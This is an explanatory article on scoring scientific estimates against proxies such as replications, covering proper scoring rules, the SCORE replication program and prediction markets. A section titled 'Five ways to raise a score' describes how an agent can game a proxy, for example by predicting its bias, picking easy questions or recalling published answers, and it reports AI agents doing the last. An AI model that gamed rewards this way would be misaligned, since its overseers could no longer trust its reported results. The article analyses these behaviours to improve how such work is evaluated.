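# Scoring scientific estimates when the true answer arrives late or never

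## What does it mean to score an estimate without knowing the truth?

Scoring an estimate means giving it a number based on how far it was from the right answer, usually called the ground truth. Meteorologists began scoring probability forecasts this way around 1950, and organizers of forecasting tournaments and developers of AI systems have since adopted the practice. Whether it rained is known by the evening, but the size of an effect in medicine or economics may stay unknown for years or forever. The scorer then has to use a proxy, which is an observable result that stands in for the ground truth. Resolving an estimate means declaring the outcome that will be used to score it.

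In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents data from a repeated cross-national survey of social attitudes and asked whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted a hundred statistical models over ten rounds and chose one for its report, which gave an effect size, a measure of how large the relationship is. This took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Agents whose instructions included a short paragraph of pro-immigration belief tended to report positive effects, while those given an anti-immigration paragraph tended to report negative ones. The average gap was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each added point of immigrant share. Among 42 human teams that had analyzed the same data, the gap was 0.028.

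A developer who has to reward these agents today can't score them against the real effect, because nobody knows it and reading the reports does not reveal it. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and most of the human reviewers agreed in 31 of the 40 cases they saw. The pass rate did not differ noticeably between the opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues also ran the agents on a scrambled copy of the data, in which immigration had no connection with attitudes, and the two camps' estimates still differed by 0.008. A scorer could have penalized each of those estimates by its exact error because the right answer was zero, but can't do the same for the real data, where the right answer is unknown.

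Some disagreement between analysts comes from vague questions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that studied the same stock-market records. They found that trading volume rose 6.1% a year if they counted dollars and fell 4.6% a year if they counted shares. Both answers can be correct, so a question has no ground truth until it specifies the quantity to measure. But specifying the quantity is not enough to make analysts agree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the quantity in advance, and on a question about television news and political views, the analyses that passed an audit still gave estimates ranging from negative to positive.

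Developers of coding agents can run a test suite and reward a pass. Waks and Glocker (2026) observe in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that for a research agent "there is nothing to call". Developers instead reward the agent for finishing the task, producing the required files, passing software tests, or getting a high score from a language model that reads the write-up. A study with a flawed comparison can finish on schedule, and a correctly programmed metric passes its test even when the agent computes it on the wrong part of the data.

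### Late, too expensive, or never

Some answers merely come late. The training method in *Future-as-Label* (2026) has language models forecast real events and rewards them only after the events resolve. A short delay does little harm, but a long one changes what the forecaster cares about. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about an antitrust suit. A "yes" would bring many points soon, while a "no" could arrive only in five years, when the forecaster would probably no longer care about the score. The outcome can also prevent the reward from being paid. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an expert who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy and is paid by the firm at the end of the quarter. The expert does best to state a risk of zero, because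 the firm won't pay if it goes bankrupt.

Other answers can be obtained, but checking every claim would cost more than most funders can afford. A funder might afford to repeat one study in ten on new participants, though how far such a replication settles a claim is a separate question. Checking only some claims can still preserve the incentive to report honestly. Lehmann notes that a suitable scoring rule keeps its properties when multiplied by a constant, and a fixed chance of checking acts as such a constant. A forecaster who faces a one-in-ten chance of a check therefore has the same best report as one who is certain to be checked, provided that the forecaster cares only about the average payoff and the report does not affect the chance of a check. However, the expected reward for careful work falls to a tenth.

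Some answers never arrive. A government that rejects a policy will not see what the policy would have done. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish two ways a forecast of the form "if we do A, then Y" can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about every action that could actually follow it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that will not. Outcomes can test only observational correctness. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, address what they call "unanswerable questions" by having forecasters predict one another's forecasts, one of several methods called peer prediction. Another approach is to ask about an artificial world such as a game, where a replay can supply the missing answer, though only about the game.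 The benchmark *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) resolves forecasts by replaying a stored game, an idea that the US intelligence research agency IARPA had proposed in 2017 for "what if" forecasts about games of Civilization.

Strictly speaking, most true effect sizes are never observed, even when the policy went ahead and there is plenty of money for studies. Every new study measures the effect with sampling error, which a larger study reduces but doesn't eliminate. Anyone who scores estimates of effect sizes outside a simulation is therefore scoring them against a proxy, and the practical question is how the proxy's error affects the forecaster's incentives.

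### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a report and an outcome and returns a number. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, first stated the requirement clearly in 1956. Take the score as a penalty, so that lower is better, and write S(P, Q) for the average penalty of someone who reports the probabilities P when outcomes follow the probabilities Q. The rule is proper if

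S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In plain terms, a person who believes Q cannot expect to do better than by reporting Q.

The standard example for a yes/no event is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports p expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecaster reports 0.7, and rises to 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1. No report can avoid the 0.21, because it comes from uncertainty about the event itself. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) uses 1 − (p − y)², which makes higher scores better but keeps the same incentive. AI developers also train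 directly on the Brier score. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent's reward is the negative Brier score on real events, and forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight days of training.

The usual penalty for an effect size is squared error, (x − outcome)², where x is the reported number. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains that squared error rewards reporting the mean of one's beliefs, while absolute error rewards reporting the median. The mean and median differ when those beliefs are skewed, so a scorer should announce the penalty before asking for the number.

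Researchers often report a range as well. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) scores 95% ranges with a proper scoring rule on a logarithmic scale. The penalty is the width of the range, plus 40 times the size of the miss if the range leaves out the true value. In the paper's example, a material's true heat conductivity is 0.70.

| Reported range | Contains the truth? | Penalty |
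|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | no | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | no | 8.66 |

They can apply the rule exactly because the "real" material in their benchmark is itself a simulation, whose properties they set. AI agents design heating experiments on it and fit a simpler simulator to the results. In tasks where the simpler simulator lacked part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, the 95% ranges from Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting contained the true properties in only 62% of cases. But when Claude predicted a further measurement on the same sample, the result fell within its stated range every time, so a scorer who had only that measurement would have found nothing wrong.

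### What a proxy does to the best report

Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is an honest forecast of whatever outcome is entered into the formula. The definition doesn't require that outcome to be the truth.

Take a claim that is either true or false, and a proxy that is sometimes wrong. Following Liu and Chen, let e₁ be the chance that the proxy shows "false" when the claim is true, and e₀ the chance that it shows "true" when the claim is false. A forecaster who gives the claim a probability q of being true expects the proxy to show "true" with probability

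q(1 − e₁) + (1 − q)e₀.

With q = 0.80, e₁ = 0.30 and e₀ = 0.05, this comes to 0.57. Under the Brier score, the forecaster should report 0.57, because reporting the real belief, 0.80, worsens the score by 0.053 on average.

For effect sizes the result is simpler still. Let the true effect be θ and let the proxy be

Z = θ + b + ε,

where b is a constant bias and ε is noise with mean zero and variance v. The penalty for reporting x is (x − Z)². Expanding it gives

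(x − θ − b)² − 2(x − θ − b)ε + ε².

The middle term averages to zero and the last averages to v, so the expected loss is

(x − θ − b)² + v.

Noise adds the same amount, v, to every forecaster's expected loss, so it cancels when two forecasters are compared, and whoever would have won against the truth still wins on average. Bias can change the winner because it moves the report with the lowest expected loss from the true value θ to θ + b, where b is the bias. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and the bias is also 0.10. A forecaster who reports the truth has an expected loss of (0.10 − 0.20)² + v = 0.01 + v. One who reports 0.20, twice the true effect, has an expected loss of only v. Reducing the noise lowers v for both forecasters and leaves the 0.01 difference unchanged.

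A noisy proxy that ranks two forecasts correctly on average can still misrank them in a single comparison. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) shows that, for forecasts of how much asset prices will swing, the chance of this at a single time point may not be small. Suppose the example above had no bias and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly the sampling error of a standardized difference between two groups of fifty people. The forecaster who reports the true 0.10 would still lose to the one who reports 0.20 about 40% of the time on a single claim. That falls to about 11% over 25 independent claims and below 1% over 100. With the bias of 0.10 restored, the truthful forecaster wins about 40% of single comparisons but fewer than 1% of contests over 100 claims, because adding claims averages out the noise but not the bias.

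Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove in general that replacing the truth with an unbiased proxy preserves expected differences in loss for squared error and the other Bregman losses, and for no others. Absolute error doesn't qualify, because noise that averages zero can still shift the median. They also show that a more precise proxy makes it easier to tell forecasters apart, and confirm this with forecasts of US economic growth.

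Their definition of "unbiased" requires the proxy to have the same expected value as the truth, given all the information available when the forecast was made. Otherwise a forecaster could predict the proxy's average error. So the b that matters is the part of the error that someone can foresee. A scorer who knows b can subtract it before scoring. But the bias may differ from claim to claim, and a forecaster who has studied the proxy may know it better than the scorer does.

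### Five ways to raise a score without being more accurate

An optimizing agent is a person or AI system that searches for whatever raises its score. It can raise its score in five ways, one of which is to predict the proxy's error.

1. Predict the proxy's error. An agent that expects the proxy to run 0.10 too high adds 0.10 to its report. It needs no accomplice and breaks no rule, since its report is an honest forecast of what the scorer will observe.

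2. Influence the proxy's outcome. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy assumed in 1956 that the forecaster cannot affect the event. Without that assumption, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove, the report with the best expected score is generally not an honest one. Proxies can be easier to move than events: Sempere and Lawsen recount that after a fake poll on a US Senate race, the price of a bet on the incumbent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

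3. Choose which questions people ask or resolve. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. At an average of 0.16, that rules out everything between 20% and 80%.

4. Coordinate with those who supply the proxy. If other people's answers settle the score, everyone can agree to answer "yes" to everything, as Liu and Chen note. One person with several accounts can do it alone.

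5. Obtain the answer improperly. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled a published finding from their training data and never analyzed the dataset in front of them. A recalled number may even be correct, but it is no evidence that the agent can estimate an effect nobody has published. Developers can hide the marking scheme, as in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), where the agent does not see the judge's criteria during training. Hiding the criteria does not remove a published result from a model's memory.

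## Does a replication tell us whether a claim is true?

A replication tests the same question as the original study in new data. One reason to settle a research claim this way is that a model cannot have memorized data that nobody has collected yet. Two cheaper checks reuse the original data. A reproduction repeats the original analysis to see whether it gives the same numbers, and in a robustness test, other analysts answer the same question with their own reasonable methods. The Center for Open Science (2026), a US nonprofit, gives these definitions in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

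The center coordinated the replications and reproductions in SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program that the US defense research agency DARPA funded from 2019. SCORE aimed to find out whether people and software can predict which published findings will replicate, and it checked their predictions against the replication results. How well those predictions indicate whether a finding is true therefore depends on how closely replication results match the truth.

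### What SCORE's replications found

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals. They made 1,500 of these eligible, but a replication went ahead only if a team had the skills, time and money. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. Every claim was a positive result, usually a statistically significant one, meaning that a result at least that far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not. Independent reviewers checked each plan, and the team registered it before running the study.

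The samples were large enough that the median statistical power, the chance of getting a significant result if the effect has the originally reported size, was 99.6%. Yet only 49.3% of papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the old one. Another 9.7% gave a significant result with the opposite pattern, and the rest showed no significant effect. These figures weight each paper equally, so each claim in a paper with three tested claims counts as a third. Weighting each claim equally raises the success rate to 55.1%, because papers with many tested claims did better. Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the sample included only 13 education papers and the differences between disciplines were not significant.

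The effects also shrank in the replications. The median correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and four papers in five had a smaller effect. We should expect some shrinkage when researchers replicate only positive results, because sampling error makes some studies overestimate an effect and others underestimate it, and the overestimates are more likely to be significant. In 200 of the papers, Tyner and colleagues coded every claim they could find, and 89.6% were significant.

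This also changes how to read the 99.6%. A replication with the median 545 observations would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.25, but would detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. If the replications' median correlation is closer to the truth, many of these "high-powered" replications had a substantial chance of missing a real effect.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Statistical significance is only one way to judge whether a replication succeeded. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the same set of replications. Several of these criteria use a 95% confidence interval, a range around an estimate calculated by a method that, over many studies, would capture the true value 95% of the time.

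| Criterion | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Significance and pattern | The replication is significant and has the original pattern |
| Subjective interpretation | The replication team or a project coordinator judges it a success |
| Sum of p-values | The one-sided p-values of the two studies add up to less than 0.035 |
| Skeptical p-value | The replication contradicts a prior belief just skeptical enough to cancel the original result |
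| Original effect in replication's interval | The replication's 95% interval contains the original effect |
| Replication effect in original's interval | The original's 95% interval contains the replication effect |
| Prediction interval | The replication effect lies within a 95% range that allows for sampling error in both studies |
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined give a significant effect with the original pattern |
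| Bayesian meta-analysis | The two studies combined give at least moderate evidence of an effect |
| Small telescopes | The replication effect is not significantly smaller than one that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting |
| Bayes factor | The replication data favor an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 |
| Replication Bayes factor | The replication data fit an effect like the original better than no effect |
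| Correspondence test | The two effects are equivalent or differ only trivially |

Replication success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. The highest rate came from the meta-analysis, which counts the original study's positive result as part of the evidence, and the lowest came from requiring the replication's interval to contain the original effect. A real effect can fail that requirement if the original study overestimated it, or if the effect is much larger in the replication. Some of the spread arises because several criteria need statistics that not every study provides, and one was usable for only 66% of the papers. The teams' subjective verdicts correlated almost perfectly with statistical significance (0.98), but the median correlation between two criteria was only 0.51.

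The criteria can give different answers for the same pair of results. Suppose an original study compares two groups of 50 people and finds a standardized difference of d = 0.50, meaning that the group averages are half a standard deviation apart. A replication with two groups of 200 finds d = 0.15. The standard errors, which measure sampling error, are about 0.20 and 0.10.

1. Significance in the same direction. Divide the replication's estimate by its standard error: 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. Significance requires at least 1.96, so the replication fails.

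2. Original effect inside the replication's interval. The interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or −0.05 to 0.35. The original 0.50 lies outside it, so the replication fails again.

3. Meta-analytic combination. Weight each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which gives 25 for the original and 100 for the replication. The combined estimate is (25 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.15) / 125 = 0.22, with a standard error of 1/√125 = 0.089. The ratio is 2.46, so the replication succeeds.

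Now keep both estimates fixed and change only the size of the replication.

| People per group in the replication | Its 95% interval | Significant? | Contains the original 0.50? | Combined estimate significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.24 to 0.54 | no | yes | yes |
| 200 | −0.05 to 0.35 | no | no | yes |
| 800 | 0.05 to 0.25 | yes | no | yes |

The replication found 0.15 at both sample sizes, but the larger sample changes the result from failure to success under the significance criterion and from success to failure under the interval criterion. A scorer who reports only that a claim "replicated" omits most of what a forecaster needs to know.

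### Cheaper checks on the original data

Reproducing an analysis requires the data but no new participants. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 of the SCORE papers and obtained them from the authors for only 24%. For some others, they rebuilt the dataset from public sources such as a census. Of the 143 papers they tested, 54% reproduced precisely, with every statistic matching. About 74% reproduced at least approximately, with every statistic within 15% of the published value and p-values within 0.05.

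According to the Center for Open Science, analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers when both data and code were available, compared with 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset. A paper may therefore fail to reproduce because it contains an error or because its description is too incomplete to follow. An agent that publishes tidy data and working code will pass this check whether or not its claim is true.

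Robustness tests go further because the analysts do not follow the original analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five analysts reanalyze the data independently. Other researchers then judged whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 d of the original effect, and 57% within 0.2 d. Analysts agreed more about conclusions than effect sizes, with 74% reaching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% finding the opposite. Aczel and colleagues conclude that nobody should simply assume that a result from a single analysis would survive other reasonable ones.

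AI agents have made this kind of reanalysis cheap. Each analysis in the immigration study described earlier cost a dollar or two. But every reanalysis of a dataset is subject to the same sampling error. If the original participants happened to show an effect that the wider population lacks, a hundred competent analysts can all find that effect in the data.

A reproduction or a reanalysis takes less work than a replication, but the evidence from SCORE suggests that a scorer can't use either in its place. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared reproducibility, robustness and replicability across SCORE and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the pairs. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because whether a claim reproduced partly determined whether it was tested for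 robustness. Other possible signs of credibility were also only weakly correlated with the three measures, with a median of 0.08, ignoring sign. Of the six disciplines, education had the highest replication rate and the lowest reproduction rate, while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproduction rate.

### What a failed replication can mean

A true claim can fail to replicate. The simplest reason is chance, and how often that happens depends on the replication's power to detect the real effect, whose size nobody knows. Suppose half of the claims in a field are true, the real effects are correlations of 0.10, and every replication has 545 observations. A true claim then gives a significant result in the right direction about 65% of the time, and a false one 2.5% of the time. A success raises the probability that the effect exists from 50% to about 96%, but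 a failure lowers it only to about 27%. If the power were 99.6%, a failure would lower it to less than 1%. At 65% power, a forecaster who is 80% sure that such an effect exists should give a successful replication a probability of only about 52%.

Original authors more often point to a change in the setting. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim. If the claim was about biracial leaders, using the current president would change the question. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, gives a similar example of a video that people found funny 15 years ago and may not find funny now.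 It says failed replications are useful because they show where a finding holds and where it does not.

This defense has some force, but an author who says that the effect depends on the setting is admitting that the published claim was too broad, unless the paper already named the setting. The explanation can also fit any failed replication unless someone says in advance where the effect should appear. SCORE dealt with this by having the replicators, the reviewers and, in many cases, an original author discuss the design before the study began. An objection made at that stage deserves more weight than the same objection made after a failure.

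If changing times explained most of the failures to replicate, older papers should have failed more often. Tyner and colleagues found no significant relation between a paper's year of publication and whether it replicated (p = 0.14). This is limited evidence, because all the papers came from a single decade and a sample of 164 could easily miss a moderate trend.

A team can also run a replication badly, despite peer review. And teams completed only the replications that were feasible. Psychology supplied about 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed replications. Tyner and colleagues note that there are equally plausible arguments for expensive studies replicating better or worse than cheap ones. This selection doesn't affect the verdict on any single claim, but it matters when using SCORE's 49% as the starting probability for an untested claim of a different kind.

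A successful replication is better evidence that a pattern exists than that the proposed explanation is correct. Suppose surveys show that people who own boats live longer. New surveys may confirm this every time, but the claim that boats lengthen life would still be false if wealth explains both. A replication with the same confounding factor or faulty measure as the original study will repeat its mistake.

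### How to pass without being right

All the SCORE papers appeared before the program began, so no author wrote one to pass its tests. We can infer little from the success rates about what would happen if researchers or AI agents earned rewards for claims that replicate.

If agents were rewarded when their claims replicated, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to claim something nobody doubts, such as that taller people tend to weigh more. Tyner and colleagues point out that the best replication rate for science is unknown, because risky research produces many false leads along with an occasional large discovery. The reward would push agents away from risky research.

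An agent can also word a claim so that a large enough sample is almost bound to confirm it. "X is positively related to Y" is true even if the correlation is only 0.02, which accounts for 0.04% of the variation in Y. A replication with about 26,000 observations has a 90% chance of finding that correlation significant, and some public surveys are that large. The agent only needs to guess the direction correctly and ask for as much data as possible.

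Some criteria for a successful replication favor small studies. If the replication's interval has to contain the original effect, the original author benefits from a small replication, because its interval is wide. If the original study's interval has to contain the replication effect, the author benefits from having run a small original study. Under this second criterion, if the original study found d = 0.50 with 50 people per group, a replication effect from about 0.11 to 0.89 counts as a success. With 20 per group, the range is about −0.12 to 1.12, so even a replication that finds no effect counts.

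The meta-analytic criterion can be nearly impossible to fail. An original estimate might be five standard errors above zero, perhaps because the author tried many analyses and reported the best one. If an equally large replication came out two standard errors below zero, which is significant in the opposite direction, the combined estimate would still be significantly above zero.

Original authors have good reason to lobby over a replication's protocol and the criterion for judging it. SCORE invited them to help review replications that collected new data, but independent editors made the final decision. It excluded them from reviewing replications that used existing data, because they might have been tempted to run the test before commenting on the plan. Registering the criterion in advance prevents anyone from choosing among the thirteen criteria after seeing the result, though people may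 instead argue over the choice before registration.

Finally, an author can make a claim hard to test. When a failed claim carries a heavy penalty and an unchecked one carries none, keeping the data private is a sensible strategy. A scorer could remove that advantage by treating missing data as a failure, but would then punish authors who legally can't share their data.

### Scoring the effect size instead

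Many of these tricks rely on a pass/fail threshold. A scorer can avoid the threshold by asking for a number and penalizing the squared difference between that number and the replication's estimate. In the invented example, the author who reported 0.50 receives a penalty of (0.50 − 0.15)² = 0.1225 whether the replication had 50, 200 or 800 people per group. A larger sample makes the comparison less noisy without favoring the author. A claim that two things are "positively related" earns no credit until its author says how strongly.

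Noise is still a problem when judging a single claim. With 545 observations, the 95% interval around a small correlation extends about 0.08 on either side, which is almost as large as the median replication effect.

An agent can also still score well by choosing easy questions. If it predicts a correlation of 0.02 for a trivial question and is right, it gets a nearly perfect score. The scorer can address this by assigning the questions, or by comparing the agent's error with that of a simple rule on the same questions. One such rule, based on SCORE's medians, is to report 40% of the published correlation, which turns 0.25 into 0.10. An agent could follow this rule without reading any papers and would probably look skilled compared with the original authors, so the comparison has to include it.

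Whether the rule brings the agent closer to the truth depends on why the replications found smaller effects. If the original studies overestimated, the lower number is more accurate. But if the replication teams weakened the effects, for instance by using materials that no longer worked on their participants, the agent is only predicting the proxy's bias. The fall from 0.25 to 0.10 fits either explanation. Effects shrank less in replications that used existing data (from 0.13 to 0.10) than in those that collected new data (from 0.28 to 0.11). Collecting new data may have introduced problems, or the smaller published effects may just have had less room to fall.

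People would also still have reason to lobby over the protocol, because changing the materials or the participants can move the estimate under any scoring rule. They could now argue about the common scale too. Tyner and colleagues could express the results of 157 of the 164 papers as correlations, and some of those conversions were approximations.

A better scoring rule also doesn't make replications cheaper or faster. SCORE allowed up to $10,000 for a study with new participants, and its teams collected data from about February 2019 to March 2023. They completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. The claims in the other 1,336 papers can be scored only by a cheaper method, such as forecasting how a replication would have turned out.

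## How well do markets and expert panels predict replications?

A researcher can read a paper and guess in a few minutes whether its finding would replicate, and a bet gives them a reason to guess carefully. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academics win publications, grants and tenure by telling a good story rather than by being right. He proposed "idea futures", a betting market on disputed scientific questions, and published the proposal in a journal under the same title in 1995. In his scheme, a bank sells two coupons together for $10. One pays $10 if a claim is true, and the other pays $10 if it is false. Traders buy and sell the coupons separately, so a price of $3.20 for the first coupon implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

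One of Hanson's examples was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, about thirty years before geologists began to take it seriously. With a market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds that implied a 20% chance of being right, and his opponents would have had to accept that estimate or bet against it. But Hanson imagined a panel of geologists settling the bet a century later. Replication markets settle sooner because people bet on the result of one new study, so their prices are forecasts of that result, which is a proxy for whether the original claim is true.

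Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first replication market alongside the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated studies from three psychology journals. Researchers traded on 44 findings in two batches, in November 2012 and October 2014. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the 40 findings with complete records, of which only 15 had replicated. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly for 28 findings (70%), while the traders' average answers in a survey beforehand were correct for 23.

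### How a trade works

In a replication market, a "yes" contract pays 1 point if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% should be willing to pay up to 0.60 points for one. With only a few dozen traders, a buyer may find no seller, so the organizers use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price that depends on how many contracts it has already sold. Most replication markets have used a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson devised after his original proposal.

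Let y and n be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that the program has sold. It calculates

C = b × log₂(2^(y/b) + 2^(n/b)),

and a buyer pays however much the purchase increases C. The price of one more "yes" contract is

2^(y/b) / (2^(y/b) + 2^(n/b)).

The organizers choose b, and moving the price takes more money when b is larger. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) set b at 100 and gave each trader 100 points in a market on SCORE's overall replication rates. The following example uses the same settings for a purchase that moves the price of a single study from 0.50 to 0.60.

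1. Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero. The price is 0.50 and C is 100.

2. The trader buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 0.60. This happens when 2^(y/100) equals 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, which takes 58.5 contracts.

3. C is now 100 × log₂(2.5), or 132.2. The trader pays the increase of 32.2 points, an average of 0.55 per contract.

4. If the study replicates, the contracts pay 58.5 points and the trader gains 26.3. If it fails, the trader loses the 32.2.

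A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 2.9 points. The next contract would cost slightly more than 0.60 but be worth only 0.60 to this trader, who therefore does best to stop buying when the price reaches 0.60. The gain of 26.3 equals 100 × log₂(0.60/0.50), and the loss equals −100 × log₂(0.40/0.50). The market therefore applies a proper scoring rule to each price change, and traders earn points only by improving on the previous price. The organizers cover the program's losses, which can reach 100 points on each study.

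In practice, the price may differ from what traders believe. Some run out of points and others dislike risk.

### What the early markets achieved

Gordon and colleagues pooled the first market with three later ones. They counted a price of 0.50 or more as a prediction that the study would replicate.

| What the project replicated | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
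|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies from three psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Experiments from two economics journals | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, so traders could tell stronger findings from weaker ones, but they overestimated the overall replication rate by about 14 percentage points. The markets' predictions of failure were right about 90% of the time, compared with only about 66% for predictions of success. In economics, someone who predicted that every experiment would replicate would have been right 61% of the time, the same as the market.

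Some of this optimism may have been justified. The first two projects had about 90% power to detect effects of the published size, so they may have missed real but smaller ones. The project on *Nature* and *Science* papers used larger samples to reduce this risk, and its average price was less than two points too high. But low power can't be the whole explanation, because Many Labs 2 had very large samples and its prices were still 19 points too high, perhaps partly because it required a p-value below 0.0001 for success.

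A newer test gave weaker results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on 28 well-known studies of social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating. Each trader received $50 to trade with. The markets predicted that 70% of the studies would replicate, and 57% did. They were right about 18 of the 28, only two more than if they had predicted that every study would replicate. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. That interval includes the earlier 0.58, so these markets may not have been any less accurate than the earlier ones.

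Surveys do nearly as well as markets and cost less to run. In the pooled data, the average survey answer had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcome. Markets classified 73% of outcomes correctly and surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, average survey answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes of 26 later replications.

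Gordon and colleagues found that markets had a significantly lower absolute error than surveys. Absolute error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), and forecasters can lower the error they expect by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but 0.30 if they report 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, which may account for some of the markets' advantage. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a similar lead for markets in absolute error (0.40 against 0.46), but hardly any in the Brier score (0.22 against 0.24), which does not reward exaggeration.

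Organizers who run a market can keep it short. In the pooled data, 65% of the eventual improvement in the accuracy of prices came within the first hour and 90% within the first week.

### The two human forecasting teams in SCORE

SCORE needed forecasts for thousands of claims and gave the job to two teams with different methods. One team, Replication Markets, planned to cover 3,000 claims in monthly rounds of about 300 (Gordon 2021, *Estimating credibility of science claims*). Each round began with a week of surveys, in which participants forecast claims in batches of ten and competed for prizes, followed by two weeks of trading. Contracts paid out only for the few claims that someone later tested.

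Before the first round, the team also asked 226 people about replication rates in general. Their average forecast for SCORE as a whole was 49%, almost exactly what SCORE later found. Their forecasts for particular fields were much worse. They expected the highest rate in economics (58%) and the lowest in psychology and education (42% each). In SCORE's results, economics had the lowest rate and education the highest, although the differences between fields were not significant. They also expected papers from 2017 and 2018 to replicate more often than papers from 2009 and 2010 (55% versus 43%), but SCORE found no significant trend.

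The other team was repliCATS, based at the University of Melbourne. It used a method for structured group discussion called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate" (repliCATS project, *Resources for repliCATS participants*).

1. Investigate. Each participant reads the paper alone. They give a lowest plausible probability that the claim will replicate, a highest one and a best estimate, and write down their reasons.

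2. Discuss. Participants see one another's numbers and reasons and argue about them.

3. Estimate. Each participant answers again and may change their numbers.

4. Aggregate. The organizers combine the second set of answers with a formula. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* contains judgments on 4,000 claims and the results of 38 such formulas.

Participants give their first answers before the discussion so that a confident speaker can't set everyone's starting point. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) say the main limitation of the process is its reliance on human effort, because participants get tired.

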